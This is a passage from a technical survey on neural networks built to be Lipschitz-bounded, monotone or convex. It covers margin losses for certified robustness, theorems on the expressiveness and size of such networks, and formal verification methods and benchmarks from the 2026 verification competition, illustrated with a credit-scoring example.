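Multiplying all of an ordinary network's scores by ten enlarges the gaps between its scores, but it also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by ten, so the certified radius stays the same. With the constant fixed at 1, a network can enlarge a gap only by changing its function. If the loss counts only wrong answers, training does not encourage this change, and the certified radii would be correct but nearly zero.

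The hinge loss sets a target. For a desired radius $\varepsilon$ it is

$$\max\big(0,\;\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon-M\big),$$

where $M$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. (Brau and colleagues print $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ in this formula, but their definition of certified accuracy implies $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$.) With $L=1$ and a target of 108/255, a gap of 0.42 gives a loss of about 0.18, so training keeps enlarging the gap. With a target of 72/255 the loss is already zero.

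Tsuzuku and colleagues build the same target into the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. During training they add $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$ to the score of every wrong class, so the correct class must outscore each of them by at least that much. They warn against setting $\varepsilon$ too high because, in the extreme case, the best network under this loss gives every image the same scores.

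Another approach rewards larger gaps without any upper limit. Lai and colleagues object that a network with a small Lipschitz constant can't have a large gap on every image, so it should not spend its limited capacity on images that already have one. Their *logit annealing loss* first subtracts an offset $\xi$ from the correct class's score and divides all scores by a temperature $T$. If $p$ is the resulting probability of the correct class, the loss is

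$$-T\,(1-p)^\beta\log p.$$

The factor $(1-p)^\beta$ shrinks the loss as $p$ approaches 1. For example, with two classes, $\xi=0.3$, $T=0.1$ and $\beta=2$, an image with a gap of 0.42 has $p\approx0.77$ and an image with a gap of 0.6 has $p\approx0.95$. The factor raises the ratio of the first image's loss to the second's from about 5 to about 130, so training concentrates on the image with the smaller gap.

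On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with an added, unlimited reward for larger gaps, and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii also had a higher variance with the added reward (0.100) than with logit annealing (0.080).

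## What each constraint rules out: theorems on expressiveness and size

Suppose the right credit score rises by one point over the first year of on-time payment and falls back over the second, so that $h(0)=0$, $h(1)=1$ and $h(2)=0$. If a monotone function $g$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of $h$ at these three points, then

$$1-\varepsilon\;\le\;g(1)\;\le\;g(2)\;\le\;\varepsilon,$$

and therefore $\varepsilon\ge\frac12$. A convex function also misses by at least half a point, and a function with a Lipschitz constant of $\frac12$ misses by at least a quarter. More units or more data cannot help, because $h$ lies outside the class. The designer accepts this loss on purpose, and it matters only if the true function lacks the property.

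An architecture can also unintentionally exclude functions that have the required property. For example, ReLU networks with non-negative weights cannot approximate a score that rises and then levels off. Even when a universal approximation theorem shows that an architecture can come arbitrarily close to every function in a class, the network required may have far too many units or layers to build.

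Ordinary ReLU networks, the baseline for comparison, need only one hidden layer to approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) proves that two hidden layers can reproduce every continuous piecewise-linear function exactly.

### How many layers a monotone network needs

Sill proved in 1997 that his min-max networks, which have a fixed number of layers, can approximate every continuous monotone function on a bounded region. Later results concern networks of threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. With non-negative weights, one hidden layer of these units is not enough to approximate every such function. For example, suppose a score based on on-time payments and income, each on some scale, should be 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. These scores are consistent with monotonicity,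 since $(1,1)$ lies below neither $(2,0)$ nor $(0,2)$.

Take a unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that is active at $(1,1)$. If $w_1\ge w_2$, then $2w_1\ge w_1+w_2$, so the unit is also active at $(2,0)$. Otherwise it is active at $(0,2)$. A unit that is active at the origin is active at all four points. Adding up the units gives, for every such network $N$,

$$N(2,0)+N(0,2)\;\ge\;N(1,1)+N(0,0).$$

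The required scores would make this $0\ge1$, so the network misses at least one of them by $\frac14$ or more, however many units it has. The argument adapts an example from Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*. (Their version leaves out the origin, and a network with an output bias of $-1$ can fit the remaining three points.)

More layers solve the problem. Daniels and Velikova proved in 2010 that monotone threshold networks can approximate every continuous monotone function, but their construction uses one hidden layer per input, or 20 for the bank. Mikulincer and Reichman reduced this to three hidden layers for any number of inputs and left open whether two are enough.

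Sartor and colleagues extended the three-layer result from threshold units to any monotone activation that levels off on at least one side, provided the side alternates from layer to layer. Their theorem is stated for four layers because it counts the output layer. They explain why the mixed activations of Runje and Shankaranarayana worked well with only a few layers, even though the best bound at the time on the number of layers needed grew with the number of inputs. It is still not known whether activations that never level off, such as leaky ReLU, can also work.

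### A proof in four steps

The proof of Sartor and colleagues builds a network that fits any finite set of monotone data. Take three applicants, P, Q and R, with scores of 500, 600 and 650, and rank them by score. If two scores tie, an applicant whose record is no better in any input must come first. (Sartor and colleagues allow ties in any order, but the next step can then fail.)

The first hidden layer uses ReLU units to separate pairs of applicants. If applicant R scores higher than applicant Q, then by monotonicity R must have a larger value than Q in at least one input. Some plane with non-negative weights therefore has Q on its lower side and R on its upper side, and a ReLU unit can be zero on the lower side and positive on the upper side.

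The second hidden layer uses the reflected ReLU, $\min(z,0)$, to form intersections of half-spaces. The unit for P adds the first-layer units that separate P from Q and from R, multiplies the sum by a large weight and subtracts 1. Its output is $-1$ where both first-layer units are zero, and 0 where their sum is large enough, so it marks a region that contains P but neither Q nor R. The unit for Q marks a region that contains Q but not R.

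The third hidden layer uses ReLU again. The unit for R adds 1 to the outputs of the units for P and Q, so it outputs 0 at P and Q and 1 at R. The unit for Q adds 1 to the output of the unit for P alone, so it outputs 0 at P and 1 at both Q and R. Each unit is therefore the indicator of a level set, since it is active for one applicant and everyone ranked above that applicant.

The output layer adds the increases from one rank to the next:

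$$500+100\,u_Q+50\,u_R.$$

For R this is $500+100+50=650$. With $n$ applicants, the intermediate scores cancel in the same way:

$$f(x_1)+\sum_{j=2}^{i}\big(f(x_j)-f(x_{j-1})\big)=f(x_i).$$

The output weights are differences between ranked scores, so none is negative. With ReLU and its reflection, finite weights fit the data exactly. With activations that only approach their limiting values, the fit becomes exact as the weights grow without bound.

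A monotone network that matches a monotone function $f$ at every point of a fine grid also approximates $f$ between those points. Any input $x$ lies in a grid cell with a lowest corner $p$ and a highest corner $q$. Both $f(x)$ and the network's output at $x$ lie between $f(p)$ and $f(q)$, so they differ by at most $f(q)-f(p)$, which shrinks as the grid gets finer.

### The price in units

The first layer in this proof has one unit per pair of points, or about 50 million for 10,000 applicants. Mikulincer and Reichman's construction needs only $d+2$ threshold units per point, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is 220,000 units for the same applicants.

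On some data sets, a network with non-negative weights needs many more units than an ordinary one. Suppose each applicant's record is at least as good as the previous one's in every respect. Along this chain, a threshold unit with non-negative weights can switch on once and never off again, so $k$ units can distinguish at most $k+1$ applicants. If all the scores differ, the first layer needs about one unit per applicant. Ordinary units can switch on and off several times if the chain is curved. Mikulincer and Reichman cite results that, for $n$ applicants with $d$ inputs each, ordinary networks need on the order of $n/d$ units with one hidden layer, if the points are in general position, and $\sqrt n$ with more layers. For 10,000 applicants with 20 inputs, that is 500 units with one hidden layer or 100 with more, ignoring constant factors.

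To approximate a whole function on the unit cube within $\varepsilon$, their construction uses

$$(d+2)\left(\frac{L\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

units, where $L$ is the function's Lipschitz constant. With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 800 units for two inputs and about $2\times10^{34}$ for 20. The figure is an upper bound that has to cover the most awkward function in the class, so it does not show that monotonicity itself is expensive.

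Mikulincer and Reichman also prove that there is a monotone function of $d$ inputs that an ordinary threshold network can approximate to any fixed accuracy using a number of units polynomial in $d$. A threshold network with non-negative weights needs at least $e^{d^\alpha}$ units to get within $\frac12$ of the same function, for some fixed $\alpha>0$. The function extends a yes-or-no question about graphs, due to Éva Tardos, in which adding a connection can change the answer only from no to yes. Computer scientists already knew that logic circuits can answer this question efficiently only if they may use negation. Mikulincer and Reichman translate that result to neural networks, where negative weights take the place of negation.

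The theorem describes the worst case, and nothing suggests that credit scores resemble Tardos's function. It also covers only threshold networks with non-negative weights, so the proof does not apply to, for example, a bounded network plus a linear term, which can have weights of either sign.

### The largest of two numbers

A ReLU network with non-negative weights is both monotone and convex, but it cannot approximate every function with these two properties. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that these networks cannot approximate the monotone, convex function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ on the unit square at any depth.

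The obstacle is that raising any input of such a network never reduces a slope. With ratings of 2 and 1, the maximum has a slope of 1 in the first rating. Raising the second rating to 3 reduces that slope to 0. Networks with non-negative weights therefore also satisfy the inequality that Gammer found for his restricted networks, $F(0,0)+F(1,1)\ge F(1,0)+F(0,1)$. For the maximum, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so a network approximating it is wrong by at least $\frac14$ at one of the four corners. Bakaev and colleagues prove that the average error over the whole square also stays above a fixed constant. With three or more inputs, these networks may be unable to represent even a monotone, convex function whose slopes never fall. Nobody has yet fully described which functions they can represent.

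Some functions within their reach need many layers. An example is

$$m_n=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_n+m_{n-1}\big),\qquad m_0=0,$$

which gives the largest total over any run of months ending with the latest one, or 0 if every such total is negative. With non-negative weights it takes exactly $n$ hidden layers, while an ordinary network needs no more than two.

### Depth in input-convex networks

Input-convex networks can compute the maximum because their direct connections from the input can have weights of either sign. They can represent every convex piecewise-linear function exactly, and so can approximate every continuous convex function on a bounded region. Deschatre and Warin prove a similar theorem for the piecewise-linear version of their Kolmogorov–Arnold network, but not for the cubic version.

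The known construction is the chain with one hidden unit per layer. In Park and Kim's version, a function with $m$ pieces and $d$ inputs needs $m-1$ hidden layers and $(d+1)m$ parameters. A function with 1,000 pieces would need 999 layers, which would be impractical to train.

Bakaev and colleagues show that an input-convex ReLU network needs exactly $n-1$ hidden layers to compute the maximum of $n$ separate inputs, however wide the layers are. An ordinary ReLU network can compare the inputs in pairs, using $\max(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+b$, and then compare the larger values in the same way, roughly halving the number of candidates each round. From the second round on, $b$ is the output of earlier ReLUs, so subtracting it requires a negative weight on a hidden unit. An input-convex network can subtract only affine functions of the input, so it has to add the inputs to the comparison one at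 a time.

| Network | Hidden layers for the largest of 20 numbers |
|---|---|
| ReLU with weights of either sign | 2, or 5 with a knockout tournament |
| Input-convex with ReLU | 19 |
| Input-convex with pairwise maxima in place of ReLU | 5 with a knockout tournament |
| ReLU with non-negative weights only | Impossible |

The two-layer network in the first row is of theoretical interest only. *Two hidden layers suffice* (2026) constructs it explicitly for $N$ numbers, with $2^{O(N\log N)}$ units in the second layer. Ignoring constants, that is about $10^{26}$ units for 20 numbers. The tournament is a fairer comparison. It shows that much of the extra depth comes from the choice of activation, because the tournament needs no negative weights on hidden units if ReLU is replaced with the maximum of two neurons, as Gammer does for a different reason.

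The depth gap exists even with few inputs. For every $k$, Bakaev and colleagues construct a convex function of three inputs that an ordinary network can compute with two hidden layers but an input-convex ReLU network cannot compute with $k$ hidden layers.

### When a slope of 2 outweighs a slope of −1

Gagneux and colleagues showed that input-convex networks with one hidden layer can compute every convex function that an ordinary network of the same shape can. A negative output weight breaks convexity unless several units share a kink, and such units can be merged into one using a direct connection from input to output.

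With two hidden layers the answer is no. Their counterexample has two units in each hidden layer:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(-a+b-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+b-0.5),$$

where $a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. The weight of $-1$ on $a$ breaks the sign rule. When $x_1$ rises past zero, the first term can contribute a slope of $-1$, which on its own would bend the function downward. But the first term is active only if $b>1+a$, and then $2a+b$ exceeds 0.5, so the second term is active too and contributes a slope of $+2$. The total slope rises from 0 to 1.

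For instance, at $x_2=2$ the function takes the values 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 5.5 at $x_1=-1$, 0, 1 and 2. The slopes between them increase from 0 to 1 to 2, as convexity requires. The remaining kinks also bend upward, so $f$ is convex everywhere.

Gagneux and colleagues prove that no input-convex network with two hidden layers of two units can compute $f$, even with direct connections. But $f$ has six affine pieces, so by Park and Kim's construction an input-convex network with five hidden layers of one unit each can represent it. This network satisfies the sign rule by using more depth, but it has only 18 parameters, compared with 15 in the original.

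For functions in general, the number of inputs matters more. Park and Kim consider smooth convex functions of $d$ inputs and measure the error in values and slopes together. With $m$ affine pieces, the error shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/d}$, and no maximum of $m$ affine functions can improve on this rate in the worst case. Halving the error therefore takes $2^d$ times as many pieces, or about a million times as many for 20 inputs.

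Input-convex networks may need fewer parameters than this suggests, because one unit can contribute to many pieces. By Gammer's formula, a single hidden layer of 100 units with three inputs can produce 166,751 pieces. But those units have only 400 weights and biases, so the pieces cannot all be set independently.

### Approximating every 1-Lipschitz function

Plain ReLU networks with layer norms of at most 1 cannot represent even the absolute value, although it is 1-Lipschitz. Anil and colleagues prove that sorting activations remove this kind of limitation. Their proof uses a restricted version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximating continuous functions.

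A collection of real-valued 1-Lipschitz functions on a bounded region can approximate every real-valued 1-Lipschitz function on that region arbitrarily well if it meets two conditions. First, the maximum and minimum of any two members must also belong to the collection. Second, for any two points and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some member must take those values at those points.

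To see why, fix a point $x$. For every other point $y$, choose a member that equals $f$ at both $x$ and $y$. By continuity, it stays above $f-\varepsilon$ in a neighbourhood of $y$. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the region, and the maximum of the corresponding members is above $f-\varepsilon$ everywhere and equal to $f$ at $x$. Repeating this for other choices of $x$ gives functions that each stay below $f+\varepsilon$ near their own $x$, so the minimum of finitely many of them is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere.

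Networks with sorting activations meet both conditions. An affine function can take the two prescribed values, and sorting the outputs of two networks that run side by side gives their maximum and minimum. But running networks side by side can break a spectral-norm limit, because two functions with Lipschitz constant 1 can form a pair with a Euclidean constant of $\sqrt2$. Anil and colleagues therefore limit the sum of absolute weights in each row after the first layer, since adding rows doesn't affect that limit. Their theorem does not cover networks made of orthogonal layers, which are the usual choice for certified image classification.

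Residual networks can get by with ReLU. With $\theta=(1,-1)$ and no bias, the convex potential layer sends $(a,b)$ to

$$\big(a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\;b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)\big)=\big(\min(a,b),\,\max(a,b)\big),$$

so it sorts its two inputs. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, by Murari and colleagues, also relies on the restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem. It proves that residual networks of this type can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region.

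Both theorems cover only functions with one output, because the proof relies on the maximum of two 1-Lipschitz functions being 1-Lipschitz, which can fail with several outputs. For a single input $x$, the functions $(x,0)$ and $(0,x)$ are 1-Lipschitz, but their entry-by-entry maximum is $(x,x)$ for positive $x$, which stretches distances by $\sqrt2$. A classifier with ten classes needs a joint bound on all its scores. Approximating each score separately keeps each constant at 1, but the ten scores together can then have a constant of up to $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that the classifier's architecture can approximate every function the joint bound allows.

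### Margins and decision boundaries

Béthune and colleagues argued in 2022 that a Lipschitz constraint limits a classifier's margins but not its decision boundaries. A two-class classifier needs only one score, whose sign gives the class. If the score has a Lipschitz constant of 50, dividing it by 50 reduces the constant to 1 and changes no decision. A 1-Lipschitz score exists even for a boundary that no known score describes, because the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is 1-Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues add that this score would give the best possible certificate, since its absolute value at any input is exactly how far an attacker must move that input to reach the boundary.

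The argument is correct, but it only shows that a suitable function exists. A network that approximates the signed distance within 0.01 is guaranteed to have the right sign only at inputs more than 0.01 from the boundary. Reproducing fine detail in a boundary therefore requires a very accurate approximation, and possibly a very large network.

Training on finite data adds another difficulty. Suppose nine borrowers at $x=0$ repaid their loans and one at $x=0.1$ defaulted, and a positive score predicts default. A 1-Lipschitz score of $-0.05$ at 0 and $+0.05$ at 0.1 classifies all ten correctly. But suppose training uses a hinge loss that asks for a margin of 1. If the score at 0 is $-s$, with $s$ between 0 and 1, the score at 0.1 can be at most $0.1-s$, and the total loss is at least

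$$9(1-s)+\big(1-(0.1-s)\big)=9.9-8s.$$

This is smallest at $s=1$, where the defaulter's score is $-0.9$, so the classifier gets that case wrong. An unconstrained network could reach zero loss with scores of $-1$ and $+1$, which takes a slope of 20. With a target margin of 0.05, the 1-Lipschitz network also reaches zero loss and makes no mistakes.

The constraint can thus reduce accuracy even though it rules out no boundary, because minimising the loss may mean getting large margins on most examples and misclassifying the rest. How much accuracy falls depends on the target margin. Part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data, whatever the architecture. No classifier can label both groups correctly and be robust at a radius of 0.06 around each, because the groups are only 0.1 apart. For the same reason, two images of different classes must be at least 0.85 apart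 for correct predictions on both to be certified at a radius of 108/255.

### What the theorems leave open about training

An approximation theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent still has to find them. Sartor and colleagues note that their networks with non-positive weights are universal approximators but may receive no gradient when the biases are zero. The weights in the proof can also be extreme. If two applicants differ by 0.01 in one input and by one point in score, a network that fits both must have a slope of at least 100 somewhere between them.

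Hoedt and Klambauer's initialization lowered the training loss of input-convex networks without changing the set of functions they can represent. Before that work, a researcher could easily have blamed the convexity constraint for high training loss that was partly due to poor initialization.

A poor fit on real data can therefore mean that the true function lacks the property, that the network is too small, or that training got stuck. Fitting a known function from the class rules out the first cause. Runje and Shankaranarayana's cubic is monotone, so the poor fit had to come from the architecture or the training, and the convexity argument shows that it was the architecture.

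## Checking an ordinary network after training

None of these limits apply if the bank trains an ordinary network and checks it afterwards. The bank can use any architecture and keep the network that fits best, as long as a verifier proves the property the bank needs. A verifier also accepts monotone networks that a sign rule rejects, such as the toy score with a weight of $-0.5$ instead of $-2$.

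The property also doesn't have to be one that is preserved when layers are composed. The bank could check whether otherwise identical applicants from two districts ever get scores more than ten points apart, which a monotone architecture does not rule out. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe benchmarks that test whether a network's settings for a power grid break physical limits, whether a controller keeps a small drone stable, and whether the predicted remaining life of an aircraft part stays in a plausible range. The version of the competition's specification language released in 2026 can also express properties that involve several runs of the same network, such as a comparison of two applicants, which the older version could not.

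### What the hardness results imply

The main objection is computational. Brau and colleagues credit Katz and co-authors with the proof, published in 2017, that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Let the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ lie between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning "true". The clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" becomes

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b),$$

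which is 0 if $a$ and $b$ are false and $c$ is true, and 1 for every other combination of true and false. For a puzzle with $m$ clauses, add up the $m$ expressions and subtract $m\,(x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1))$ for each input $x$. This penalty is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, and it is large enough that rounding the inputs never lowers the output. The output therefore exceeds $m-\frac12$ somewhere exactly when some combination makes all the clauses true. A verifier that can always settle whether it does can solve every such puzzle, and nobody knows a method that does this without exponential time in the worst case.

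Checking is difficult because there are so many possible patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. For a fixed pattern, the network is affine and the remaining check is a linear program, but 100 ReLUs have up to $2^{100}\approx10^{30}$ patterns.

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and the difficulty comes from the same patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. The constant is the steepest slope over all patterns that actually occur. In the original toy score $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, the four combinations have slopes 0, 1, $-1$ and $-2$. The slope of $-2$ would require the second ReLU to be active while the first is inactive, which is impossible for any $x$. A program that fails to exclude this combination reports a constant of 2 instead of 1.

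Both theorems are about the worst case, so neither shows that a particular credit model is hard to verify. Over a small region of inputs, many ReLUs stay on or stay off, which leaves far fewer activation patterns to check. A tool that may return "unknown" can also be fast on any network. A valid certificate needs only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

A Lipschitz-bounded network can be as hard to verify as any other network when the property being checked is not the one its designer built in. For example, dividing the puzzle network's output by a large enough constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz, but the puzzle remains just as hard.

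Brau and colleagues conclude that complete verification cannot run in real time on networks of interesting size. This matters for image classifiers, because robustness has to be checked again for each new image. Monotonicity is a property of the whole network, so the bank would have to check it only once per trained model, and could probably wait a day for the result.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

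Suppose the bank wants to check that the toy score never exceeds 1.5 for $x$ between 0 and 2. Verifiers often begin by searching for a counterexample, for instance by following the gradient uphill from several starting points. If they find one, they return "refuted" and stop. Here the search fails because the highest score is 1.

The verifier then bounds each neuron. The first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2. The input to the second, $x-1$, lies between $-1$ and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The score is the first output minus twice the second, so it lies between $-2$ and 2. These bounds are too loose to settle the question, because the upper bound combines the first ReLU's output at $x=2$ with an output of 0 from the second, which occurs only when $x\le1$.

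To keep track of this dependence, the verifier replaces each ReLU with straight lines in $x$, a step known as relaxation. The first ReLU simply equals $x$ on this range. The second has a kink, but it never falls below the line $\alpha(x-1)$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The score therefore satisfies

$$f(x)\le x-2\alpha(x-1).$$

With $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$, the right side still reaches 2. With $\alpha=\frac12$ it equals 1 for every $x$, which proves the property. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses gradient ascent to choose such slopes.

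If no choice of slopes is good enough, the verifier splits the problem into cases. For $x\le1$ the second ReLU is inactive and the score is $x$. For $x\ge1$ it is active and the score is $2-x$. The score is at most 1 in both cases, so the property holds. In a larger network, each case may need further splits, and $k$ undecided ReLUs can lead to $2^k$ cases. This method, called branch and bound, drops a case as soon as the bounds prove the property there, which avoids most of the cases when it works well. The verifier returns "proved" when no cases are left and "unknown" if it runs out of time first.

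For monotonicity, the verifier can bound the slope instead of the score. Between 0 and 2, the slope of the toy score is $1-2s$, where $s$ is 1 if the second ReLU is active and 0 if it isn't. When $s=1$, the slope is $-1$. The score falls from 0.8 at 1.2 to 0.2 at 1.8, so these two points are a counterexample. If the second ReLU had a weight of $-0.5$, the slope would be $1-0.5s$, which is never below 0.5, so the verifier could prove monotonicity without splitting into cases.

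Eleven of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition can split cases or compute exact output sets, although Brau and colleagues describe current research as focused on incomplete verification. One exception is SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that stops after searching for counterexamples and computing relaxed bounds, but still finished ninth.

Some tools also report "proved" without a proof. According to the developers' own descriptions, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, SobolBox bases this answer on sampled inputs, and NNV has a mode for large networks with only probabilistic guarantees. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one. Even a verifier with a sound method can be wrong because of rounding errors or bugs, so the bank has to trust the verifier's code. The developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, built it in two months with the AI system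 Claude Code, which did most of the work.

### Network sizes and time limits

The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 benchmarks, up from eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits averaged about two and a half minutes. The table shows some of the benchmarks.

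| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 6 minutes |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 2 minutes |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
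| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard verification is. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel vary, which may leave most of the network's ReLUs unaffected. The transformers are much smaller because their designers reduced the number of layers to two or three and replaced layer normalization with a component that is easier to verify. The transformers classify only about 60% of the images correctly. Their designers had to adapt them to the verifier, even though a verifier can in principle handle any architecture.

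The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, however many instances it leaves unsolved, so the competition's scores do not measure how much of a benchmark the tools can solve. The instances are also unrepresentative. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excludes images that a simple bounding method could verify, so tools would probably do better on a random sample.

### Checks for monotonicity

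Several benchmarks include monotonicity. In the one for aircraft parts, the verifier starts from a given sensor reading and checks shifts of 5% to 20%. This is a local property, whereas a bank wants its score to be monotone for every applicant. The larger region is harder to verify because more ReLUs can switch between active and inactive, and the bounds are looser. A benchmark introduced in 2026 has 50 monotonicity queries on 31 collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of about 100 seconds per query.

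Liu and co-authors designed a method specifically for monotonicity in 2020. For a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

the slope in the first input is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}=\sum_j v_j\,w_{j1}\,s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ is active and 0 if it isn't. A solver looks for the smallest slope over all permitted inputs, with constraints that tie each $s_j$ to the sign of $w_j\cdot x+b_j$. Since $x$ can vary continuously while each $s_j$ is 0 or 1, this is a mixed-integer program. If the minimum is not negative, the network is monotone in $x_1$. If it is negative, the program retrains the network with a heavier penalty on negative slopes and tries again.

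For deeper networks, Liu and co-authors certify two layers at a time and require each block to be monotone. This keeps each program small, but because it relies on the composition rule, it can reject a network that is monotone overall, as a sign rule can. Negative weights can still remain inside a block, because each block spans more than one layer.

Sartor and colleagues group this work with soft constraints and warn, without giving running times, that the solvers can require too much computation to be practical. The grouping fits the training stage, but once the solver has proved that a network is monotone, the guarantee for those weights is as strong as one by construction within the region the proof covers.

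Sivaraman and co-authors, also in 2020, used counterexamples in two ways. A solver finds pairs of inputs in the wrong order, and training then uses these pairs as additional examples. This reduces violations but may not remove them all, so a second step corrects the remaining ones at prediction time. For each applicant, the solver finds the highest score that the network gives to anyone with the same or fewer on-time payments and otherwise identical data:

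$$\hat f(x)=\max_{x'_1\le x_1} f(x'_1,x_2,\dots,x_d).$$

Raising $x_1$ only adds candidates, so the maximum cannot fall. At 0, 1 and 2 years, the toy score's values change from 0, 1 and 0 to 0, 1 and 1. If the solver always finds the true maximum, this works for any network, even after retraining, so the corrected model has a guarantee by construction. However, every prediction requires a solver run.

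### A check for convexity

A ReLU network consists of affine pieces, so it can violate convexity only where two pieces meet. Gagneux and colleagues prove that one pair of points per shared boundary is enough to check. If $x$ and $y$ lie on either side and the line between them crosses the boundary, the condition is

$$\big(\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\big)\cdot(x-y)\ge0.$$

In one dimension, this means the slope must not decrease from left to right. The toy score fails at $x=1$, where its slope drops from 1 to $-1$.

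They then express the condition in terms of the network's weights. Each path from a hidden unit to the output has a weight, which is the product of the network's weights along it. At any point where one hidden unit switches on and no other unit changes, the sum of the weights of that unit's paths, counting only paths whose units are all active, must not be negative.

For example, their convex network that breaks the sign rule has a unit with two routes to the output, with weights $-1$ and 2. Depending on $x_2$, both routes are active when the unit switches, or only the second, or neither. The weights of the active routes sum to 1, 2 and 0 in these cases. None of the sums is negative, so the unit passes. It would fail only if the first route could be active alone, which would give a sum of $-1$.

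The number of routes grows exponentially with depth, but the program doesn't have to list them. It records which units are active, sets the biases to zero and feeds the number 1 into the unit in question. One forward pass with these activations fixed then gives the sum.

Finding all the boundaries is harder. Gagneux and colleagues build on an algorithm by Berzins and report that it extracts the corners and edges of the pieces in a few seconds for networks with up to ten layers and hundreds of units per layer, which can have millions of pieces. But the number of possible pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. By the formula that Gammer uses, a single hidden layer of 100 units can produce 166,751 pieces with three inputs and about $7\times10^{20}$ with 20. An exact check of this kind is therefore unlikely to work for a credit model with 20 inputs unless most of those pieces lie outside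 the region of interest.

Gagneux and colleagues applied the check to 10,000 random networks of each size, all with two inputs and two hidden layers of two to seven units each. With two units in each layer, about 1.6% of the networks satisfied the sign rule, but roughly four times as many were convex. The ratio of convex networks to those satisfying the rule more than doubled with each added unit. Even at these small sizes, the sign rule rejects most convex networks. Convexity also rarely arose by chance, so an ordinary network will probably fail the check unless its training encourages convexity.

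### Structure that makes a later check cheap

A designer can also build in one property to make another easier to verify. In a Lipschitz-bounded classifier, for example, the known constant reduces the robustness check to a comparison of scores. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* uses monotone networks to prove that a system, such as a road network, never enters an unsafe state.

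Suppose $F(x)$ gives the next state of the system when the current state is $x$. A *barrier certificate* is a function $B$ with thresholds $\gamma\le\delta<\eta$ that meets three conditions:

$$B(x)\le\gamma\ \text{ for every initial state},\qquad B(x)\ge\eta\ \text{ for every unsafe state},$$
$$B(x)\le\delta\;\Rightarrow\;B(F(x))\le\delta\ \text{ for every state}.$$

The system's value starts at or below $\delta$ and can never rise above $\delta$, so the system cannot reach a state with a value of $\eta$ or more. For a general network $B$, proving the last condition means checking infinitely many states.

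Suppose $F$ and $B$ are both monotone, and let $l$ and $u$ be the lowest and highest corners of a box of states. Every state $x$ in the box satisfies $B(x)\ge B(l)$ and $B(F(x))\le B(F(u))$, so either $B(l)>\delta$ or $B(F(u))\le\delta$ is enough to guarantee the condition throughout the box.

For example, let $x$ be the density of traffic on a road, from 0 to 1, with $F(x)=\frac{x}{2}+0.1$. The initial densities go up to 0.2 and the unsafe ones start at 0.5. Let $B(x)=x$, $\gamma=0.2$, $\delta=0.4$ and $\eta=0.5$. On the box from 0 to 0.5, $B(F(0.5))=0.35$, which is below $\delta$. On the box from 0.5 to 1, $B(0.5)=0.5$ is above $\delta$, so it needs no further check. Two boxes are therefore enough to prove safety. With a single box from 0 to 1, the check fails even though the system is safe, because $B(0)=0$ is below $\delta$ and $B(F(1))=0.6$ is above it. The training program therefore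 divides the boxes further if it cannot find a certificate.

The training loss adds up the violations of these finitely many conditions. When it reaches exactly zero, the network is a valid certificate and needs no separate verifier. The dynamics can be a black box, because the program uses only the simulator's output at selected corners.

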